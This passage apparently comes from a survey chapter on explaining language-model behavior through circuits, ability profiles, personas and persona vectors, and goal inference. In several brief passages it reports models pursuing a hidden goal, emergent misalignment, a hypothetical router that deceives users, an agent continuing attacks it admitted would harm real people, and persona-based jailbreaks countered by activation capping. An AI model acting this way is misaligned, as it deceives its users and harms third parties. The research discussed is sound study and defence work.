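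The main tool for finding such parts is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on a second one with a different answer, then replaces one component's output in the first run with its value from the second. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the component matters. Faster methods estimate this effect from gradients. To test a finished circuit $C$, the researcher lets only the circuit respond to the original prompt and fixes everything else at its values from the second. If $m$ is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

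$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the empty circuit by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9.

Similar analyses followed for comparing numbers, completing acronyms and remembering which object is in which box. Most of them averaged over a whole dataset and returned one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that this assumption is true. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with box-tracking problems and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. They found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17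 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was largely the two separate circuits combined, and only 2% of its connections were in neither.

### Changing the wording

Two unrelated tasks can appear to share one circuit, and a single task might also use several. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, subject matter or complexity, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. These totals should be interpreted cautiously because 101 of the pairs come from box tracking, and some variants make the problem harder as well as different. Still, circuits transferred both ways in only 3 of the 21 pairs for indirect object identification (IOI), compared with all 9 pairs for completing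 a repeated sequence.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in GPT-2 small when they studied subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, they patched a circuit from another sentence to encourage plural verbs, but the model favored singular ones. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because nobody can try every wording.

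However, low overlap is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little in common can all be faithful to the same behavior. The search method also affects which circuits researchers find. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains, inserting corrupted values into a good run finds every link of a chain but misses parallel parts that can each do the job alone. Restoring good values in a corrupted run has the opposite weakness. In the experiment by Rai and colleagues, median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55), so their direct test of transfer is more informative.

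Some circuits also carry over well. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to 18 neurons and one attention head in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). They found this circuit using sentences like "The key to the cabinet". Giving the circuit its activations from the plural version, "The keys to the cabinet", moved the model's preference toward "are" 83% as far as changing the noun itself did. The figure was 82% on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia. However, the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb, and the researchers chose some of its neurons by hand. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing new examples did, while renaming the prompt's field labels changed it considerably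 more.

Some of the disagreement may come from how finely researchers divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and layers were consistent within a task but not specific to it, because disabling another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent.

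A circuit can also change while the task score stays nearly the same. Pythia-1B reached 99% accuracy on agreement by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and finished at 95%. Early on, two heads in its last layer carried almost all the information about grammatical number, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important.

Circuits are useful for prediction even when they don't transfer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey et al., 2026) tested 13 open models on the same problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English words, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. For each model, the researchers identified a circuit, the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers in digits, and measured how much it contributed when the problem was in words. The model almost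 always got the answer wrong when the circuit contributed little, and was more likely to be right, but still often failed, when it contributed a lot. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty predicted correctness about as well as the circuit did in English and better in Spanish and Italian, though the circuit added information in all three languages.

### What a label means outside its task

Researchers label parts of a circuit by their roles, such as "name mover". These labels could in principle become entries in a global explanation, built by studying many tasks and listing what each part of the model does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found a problem with this plan while testing an AI agent that does circuit research (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the parts of a known circuit and designed its own experiments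 to work out what each part did. The researchers then compared its descriptions with those of human experts on six published circuits.

One disagreement concerned head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which earlier researchers had labeled a "previous-token" head in the IOI circuit. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues therefore ran the model on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

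That is probably far more than chance, since a head choosing at random among 50 tokens would pick the previous one 2% of the time. But the label is wrong more than half the time as a prediction of where the head attends most. It might describe the head well on some IOI sentences and poorly on other text, or it might always have been too simple. The result also doesn't show what the head contributes to the output, because attention shows only where a head reads from. A role established on one task is a hypothesis about other inputs, and researchers have to test it again on each new kind of text.

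The cases where the agent agreed with the experts are less reassuring than they seem, because Claude could recite the IOI circuit from memory when asked directly, including individual heads and their roles.

### One prompt at a time

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in March 2025, each trace a single prompt, so they don't assume that a task has one circuit. The researchers replace parts of the model with a learned dictionary of features (properties of the text that the model represents internally). They draw a graph of the features active on the prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each one affects the others and the answer. In their best-known example, the model completes a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California,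 the model answered "Sacramento".

A graph like this is a local explanation of a replacement model, so how well it explains the original model depends on how closely the two match. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces single prompts in the original model, following the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. It then groups the traces by similarity, which is one way to build a global explanation from local ones.

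In GPT-2 small, the IOI prompts split cleanly by the order of the names. The same name mover head was active in both groups but used different information. When the answer was the second name, earlier heads had marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer came first, that signal was unavailable, and the head received more general signals about repeated structure. Pythia-160M split the same prompts mainly by their surface wording. These descriptions are suggestive at best, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 50% in Pythia passed the researchers' test for a meaningful description.

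Rai and colleagues also grouped examples by the connections each example used. Their method separated unrelated tasks perfectly, and it separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Even a good grouping loses one advantage of tasks, because somebody must work out what the examples in each group have in common, and there may be no short description.

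### Explaining success by what a task demands

The second approach needs no access to the model's internals. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate every question on 18 kinds of demand, each on a scale from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or modeling other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for modeling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

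Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale, with examples at every level, and had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The rated collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

To measure one ability, the researchers take the questions on which that demand is at least as high as every other and plot the model's success rate at each level. They then fit a falling curve,

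$$P(\text{success} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - \theta)}},$$

where $d$ is the level of demand, $k$ is the steepness and $\theta$ is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its average score on the questions behind that figure is 62%, and repeating the hardest questions 500 times would push the average below 40%. The success rate at each level would stay the same, however, and so would the ability. An ability is thus less dependent on the choice of test questions than a behavior's rate is on the choice of prompts. It is shakier for strong models, because the fit includes an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which matters more when a model still answers many of the hardest questions.

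A model's levels on the 18 abilities form its profile. Among the 15 models in the study, larger ones had more knowledge, while models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at modeling minds. A profile can also explain why a model fails a question. For example, a model at level 2 of an ability will probably get a question wrong if it demands level 4.

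In a study now published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, based on the question's 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79). *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the study, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That is a moderate gain, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

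Few of the proposed units have evidence this direct that they predict performance on new tasks. The evidence that the abilities have a causal effect is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal, but they inferred each ability from successes and failures and did not change an ability inside a model to test its effect. The scales are also not unique, since they derive partly from human psychology and the researchers got comparable predictions from only six of the dimensions.

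### No answer key

Both approaches require a correct answer. Circuit researchers compare the scores of a right token and a wrong one, and researchers can fit an ability curve only if each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Requests for a birthday poem or advice about a quarrel have no such correct answer. An evaluator can write a rubric for the poem and have a judge apply it, but the evaluator is then measuring a behavior, and the result again depends on the judge.

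A task score also leaves out how a model did the task and why. Two models may fix the same bug and both get full marks, though one adds a plain note and the other calls the user's code brilliant. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, a score for retrieving the data would not have recorded the attack on a real software project. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities too, meaning what a system tends to do. Even a full profile of a model's abilities shows only that it could carry out an attack, not what its goal would be.

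The boundaries between tasks are also unclear. People treat "2 + 5" and "two plus five" as the same task, but the models that de Varda and colleagues tested could often solve only the first. Benchmark names don't reliably mark these boundaries either. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90% on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, and any uncertainty about how to find circuits would also be uncertainty about what the tasks are. Different models would also have different tasks. Evidence from Franco and colleagues suggests that GPT-2 would have one task for sentences that name Mary first and another for those that name John first, while Pythia would divide the same sentences by their opening words.

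## Can personas and character traits be the unit?

Task scores leave out a model's manner, which people usually describe as character. Someone who knows that a colleague is vain or careful can predict much of what they will do in a new situation. A persona is a character with stable traits, and a language model can enact one. If most of a model's behavior comes from one persona, a short description of that persona could replace thousands of separate behavior rates.

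Recent work uses "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. It helps to distinguish a trait, which is a single disposition such as sycophancy, from a persona, which has many traits.

### The author and the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the best case for personas. On their view, a language model learns in pre-training to predict text written by and about people, and to do this well it has to model those people. Suppose Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue this story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. The language model is therefore something like an author, and users mostly deal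 with a character it writes. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, and they name it, survey the evidence and discuss its limits.

The view makes predictions about training. If developers train a model to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would answer that way. In a strict version, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, training resembles Bayesian updating over possible characters $c$:

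$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Suppose the training examples use archaic names for birds. A 19th-century character might start out 1,000 times less likely than a modern one, but if each example is 10 times more likely to come from the 19th-century character than from the modern one, three independent examples make the two equally likely. Models trained on such names began to answer unrelated questions as if they lived in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states.

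Marks and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Claude models have also made remarks as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about rogue AI. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal. Some learned features are active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic or secretive, and adding these features to the model's activations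 makes the Assistant behave the same way.

Most of these results were known before Marks and colleagues wrote, and a character that explains a known result is easy to find. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful (emergent misalignment), and one can explain this by saying that malicious people write insecure code. But if the model had stayed harmless, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are just careless. The bird names are better evidence, because few modern writers use them and the opposite result would have been hard to explain in terms of character.

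Some model behavior doesn't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it wasn't, and then apologized and said that it was. Marks and colleagues reply that a character may say water boils at 50°C because the author believes it, and that the language model may likewise portray the Assistant badly because of its own limits. This is plausible, but it could excuse almost any failed prediction unless someone can specify in advance which mistakes come from the language model rather than the character.

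### Agency outside the persona

Even a perfect description of the Assistant would not fully explain the system if something else in it pursued its own goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether this happens. At one end is the "operating system" view, in which the language model is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behavior comes from the characters it simulates. At the other end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the language model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off.

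A "router" would be an intermediate case, a simple mechanism that post-training adds to choose which character the model enacts. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads its users although neither Alice nor Bob lies, and an analyst who knew every trait of both characters would miss the deception.

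The evidence on these views is mixed. Outside the chat format, post-trained models still write much like pre-trained ones. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. One would expect more signs of a hidden agent with steady goals in such cases.

Another experiment points the other way. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model's next task is a probability problem (heads) or a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Continuing the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pre-trained version typically gave each outcome about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences affected text in the user's voice.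 That could mean the language model has acquired these preferences itself, or that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much. They also consider it plausible that personas will explain less as developers do more post-training.

### Turning a description into a vector

For a persona to explain a model's behavior and not just summarize it, something inside the model should correspond to it. Most researchers look for one trait at a time, using the "persona vectors" method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

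The researcher starts with a short description of a trait. A language model uses it to write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair instructs the target model to show the trait, and the other instructs it not to. The language model also writes a scoring rubric and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, half of which the researcher keeps for testing. The target model answers the other 20 under both kinds of instruction, and a judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researcher then computes the average activation $h(x)$ at one layer over the tokens of each response $x$. As for a simple behavior probe, the researcher takes the difference of means $v = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-$, where $\bar{h}^+$ is the mean of $h(x)$ over responses with the trait and $\bar{h}^-$ is the mean over responses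 without it. To steer the model, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activations, with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and has the judge score the new answers.

As with lie detectors trained on instructed lies, part of the vector may reflect the instruction to show the trait and not the trait itself.

### An audit of 53 traits

Earlier studies had covered only a few traits each. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) compiled 53 traits and tested them in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered therapy, general style and personality, elementary teaching, and work as an agent. For each trait, they measured the average score without steering, $B$, and the average gain at the highest steering strength, $\Delta$. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it and steering added little ($B \geq 70$ and $\Delta \leq 10$), and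 steerable if $B < 70$ and $\Delta \geq 10$. A trait was intractable if it had a low baseline and a gain of at most 10, or if the procedure produced no usable steering vector, as with "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write the examples.

| Domain | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
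| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (without "evil") |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent work | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The labels are coarse. Moving the baseline cutoff by 5 points changed none of them, but moving the gain cutoff by 5 points changed up to 10 per model.

To check whether the labels meant anything, Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who had not seen the results which of the 17 therapy traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven. Six of these, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. The exception was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist called desirable only in moderation. This match on 16 of 17 traits suggests that the models' defaults follow the norms developers trained them toward. But the desirability labels are one expert's opinion, and gpt-oss-20b, one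 of the two models under test, also scored the answers.

The result for agent work is weaker than it looks because the model only described what it would do in a given situation, such as when a teammate stops work near a deadline. A good answer shows that the model can describe resourceful or ethical conduct. Claude Mythos 5 often wrote that an attack would harm a real person and then continued the attack, so such answers may be poor evidence of what an agent does.

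Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly amplifies departures from a model's defaults. This is partly because a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain only 5 points. They also found that the baseline score, together with whether the model refused to produce examples, predicted the label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Good agreement is unsurprising because the baseline is part of the label's definition, but it means that an analyst could assign most of these labels by scoring behavior, without any vectors.

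We learn more from the vectors when traits interact. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, with both vectors at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, each trait scored more than 20 points lower than it had alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs of steerable traits, and none included a natural trait.

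Feng and colleagues had more success combining traits. They used the Big Five, a standard model that describes human personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, and for most traits the correlation between steering strength and score was above 0.9. However, they tested only selected combinations, while Zeng and colleagues tried every pair at maximum strength. Adding any two large vectors might disrupt a model, whatever traits they represent. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same size, so they can't tell how many of the 40 failures depended on the particular traits.

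### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play each role in answer to 240 questions under five instructions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge removed the responses in which the model hadn't taken on the role. The role's vector was the average activation over the remaining responses.

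Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to professional ones such as consultants and reviewers. The roles' positions along it were very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was only 3% of the range from the professional end.

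Only the leading direction does well on the test of uniqueness. The second was similar in Qwen and Llama (a correlation of 0.89) but not in Gemma. For the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's direction had almost nothing in common with theirs.

The "Assistant Axis" is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors, and it points in roughly the same direction as the leading component. Steering a model along this axis changes who the model claims to be. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them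 a harmful persona.

Models also move along the axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to a later question. But distance explains only part of this, because the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

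To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues limited how far its activations could move:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activation's position is 3, the formula adds $2v$ to the activation. If the position is above 5, the activation doesn't change. This "activation capping" cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

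### Traits before post-training

If post-training only selects and refines a character, the traits should already exist before it begins. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. A pre-trained model doesn't follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who had the trait and let the model continue the text. Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although the traits emerged at different times and humor had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from very early in training could still steer the finished assistant.

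The pattern mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, although its "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The results support the claim that post-training reuses existing traits. They are weaker evidence that the Assistant as a whole is one of the characters learned in pre-training, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied only four traits, none of them typical of an assistant. Lu and colleagues come closer to testing this. When they steered pre-trained models toward the Assistant, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants.

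### Lasting traits and passing states

Character traits persist, but a model's activations change with every token, so a vector that is active now might reflect a passing state. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Çelebi (2026) reports that they started from 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and that the representations influenced the model's decisions. According to a summary by Haynes (2026), *Claude Reads Its Own Emotion Research. It Was… Careful*, the vectors are local, meaning that they encode the emotion relevant at that moment and not a persistent emotional state. If so, finding "afraid" active in one reply is no evidence that the Assistant is anxious by character.

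Position on the Assistant Axis also behaves partly like a state. Lu and colleagues could predict it fairly well from the user's latest message alone, which explained 53% to 77% of its variance. So "drift" may depend more on what the user has just said than on a gradual loss of character, although a long conversation also changes what users say.

If a trait is defined as a state averaged over many contexts, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,v \cdot h(x)\,]$, its value depends on the distribution of prompts $D$, just as the rate of a behavior does. A model that seems steady with programmers may seem much less steady with people in distress.

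### When steering has the wrong effect, or none

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found directions for the Big Five personality traits that were better for detecting the traits than for changing them. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then fitted directions that predicted the scores from the model's activations. These directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, steering could make it pick the extraverted or the introverted ones. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Steering also had little effect on open-ended answers. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas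 Zeng and colleagues added theirs at every step, so weaker steering may explain part of the difference between their results.

Steering can also work but change something other than the named trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied a technique meant to stop a model from picking up a bad trait during fine-tuning. The researcher adds the trait's vector while the model trains on data that shows the trait, so that training has less reason to build the trait into the weights, and removes the vector afterwards. Tang and colleagues tried this with hallucination, the tendency to make things up. They then gave the models a standard set of harmful requests and counted how often they complied:

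| Model | Compliance without steering | Compliance with the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The "hallucination" vector thus changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Sycophancy had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied between safety tests. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors "may be partly entangled" with refusal. They also note that the hallucination data seemed to weaken refusal, so steering may have counteracted that damage. Since they ran each setting once and did not try a random vector, it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to this trait.

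A persona's name is a poor guide to its safety. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same persona can rank among a model's safest or its most dangerous, depending on how researchers induced it.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Suppose a vector does change the right trait and nothing else. It would be natural to call it the model's representation of that trait, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why this doesn't follow. For a small push, the steered output is approximately

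$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o_0(x) + \alpha J(x)\, v,$$

where $o_0(x)$ is the output without steering and the matrix $J(x)$ records how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Suppose there is a nonzero vector $v_0$ with $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$, so that moving along it has no effect. Then

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v + J(x)\,v_0 = J(x)\,v,$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. The same is true for any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For example, if an activation has three coordinates and the output depends only on the first two, then $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$ are equally good steering vectors, although the angle between them is about 79 degrees.

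A suitable $v_0$ exists only if the rank of $J(x)$ is lower than the number of coordinates, and two vectors are interchangeable on every prompt only if the same $v_0$ has no effect on any prompt. The approximation also holds only for small pushes, while steering in practice uses large ones. How much freedom remains in a real model is therefore an empirical question, and evidence from OLMo-3 suggests it is considerable. The model's earliest usable persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of roughly 73 degrees, yet they steered the same traits.

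This matters more for explanation than for control, because someone who only wants to control a model can use any of the equivalent vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues noticed that the vectors for "evil" and "impolite" developed in parallel during training and suggested that the two may be intertwined. But adding a different $v_0$ to each vector would change the angle between them without changing what either does to the output. Evidence about how traits are related therefore has to come from the vectors' effects on the output as well as from their geometry.

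### What a character description leaves out

Persona descriptions most obviously omit skills. "A patient, meticulous tutor" fits both a model that can add numbers written in Italian and one that can't. The models that de Varda and colleagues tested usually solved problems written in digits but rarely solved the same problems written in Italian words. An ordinary tutor who knows Italian could solve both. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the author (the language model) rather than its character (the Assistant), so an explanation of them has to describe the language model.

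Personas also explain little about single steps of computation. Choosing "Mary" over "John" at the end of a sentence takes several attention heads working in sequence, and there is no reason to expect a model to do this differently as a pirate than as an accountant. Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses. They think the rest probably concerns content and syntax. Most of what the models compute therefore seems to concern something other than persona, although variance is an imperfect measure of importance because a small change in activations can have a large effect on the output.

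The usual procedure begins with a written description, so it can't find a trait that nobody has named. Principal components can reveal a pattern that no one described, but only among the roles on the list, and a language model trained on human text helped write that list. A disposition specific to language models, such as treating any sign of artificiality as proof that it is being tested, might have no close human counterpart, so both methods could miss it.

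Finally, some behavior doesn't fit any character. When users asked chatbots to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output eventually came to resemble raw training text. When given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a computer program, apparently because code uses such brackets to mark a blank to be filled in. Marks and colleagues say that in cases like these the language model is no longer simulating the Assistant, so the Assistant's traits can't explain what the model writes.

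## Can goals be the unit for agents?

People usually want to know what an agent is trying to get done, but a persona description can convey that the agent is careful or vain without revealing this. A goal is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about even when circumstances change. For example, the agent that moves a customer to an earlier flight might book a free seat in one run, try a second airline in another, and ask whether the customer would accept a stopover in a third. A list of behaviors needs a separate entry for each action. The description "It is trying to get the customer an earlier flight" covers them all and lets people predict what the agent will do in untested cases, such as joining a waiting list when the flight is full.

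People explain agents by their goals without being prompted. In a study described in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations. The explanations mostly referred to a later action that depended on the current one, such as training soldiers now to attack later. Personas can have goals too, but so can programs with little or no character, such as one that plays a video game.

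### Working back from actions to a goal

*Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023) describes goal recognition as the inverse of planning, because it infers a goal from an agent's actions instead of finding actions that achieve a goal. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid toward one of three possible destinations. Its first four moves lie on the best routes to all three, so they don't indicate which one it is heading for. The fifth move counts against one destination, but the other two can't be told apart until the eighth.

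The observer in this example already has a list of three destinations. Without such a list, the usual approach is to search for a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, the value of the policy is

$$V_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

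To say that the agent pursues $R$ is to say that no other policy would do much better:

$$V_R(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. Finding such an $R$ from observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the trouble is that there are far too many solutions. If $R$ is the same constant $c$ everywhere, every policy has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers and one that does nothing at all both maximize a constant reward perfectly.

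An analyst could simply rule out constants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a worse problem remains once the agent might be irrational. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. Now define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

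$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi .$$

Suppose an agent always takes an apple over a pear. It may like apples and choose well, or it may hate apples and reliably choose what it likes least. Watching it in more situations doesn't show which is true, because both kinds of agent do the same thing in every situation. It could also have a planner that ignores rewards and always returns the same policy, in which case any reward fits its behavior.

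The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and they argue that this doesn't help either. Any planner and reward that fit must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The pair "follow this policy, and the reward is zero" contains little else, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed pair costs only a couple of minus signs more than the original. (The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.)

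Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that learn what people want, but their algebra applies to any agent. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or rationality that behavior alone cannot supply. When a coding agent passes 95% of its tests, for example, nearly everyone sensibly assumes that it isn't trying to fail them and doing a bad job of it, but that assumption comes from the analyst.

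### The coin at the end of the level

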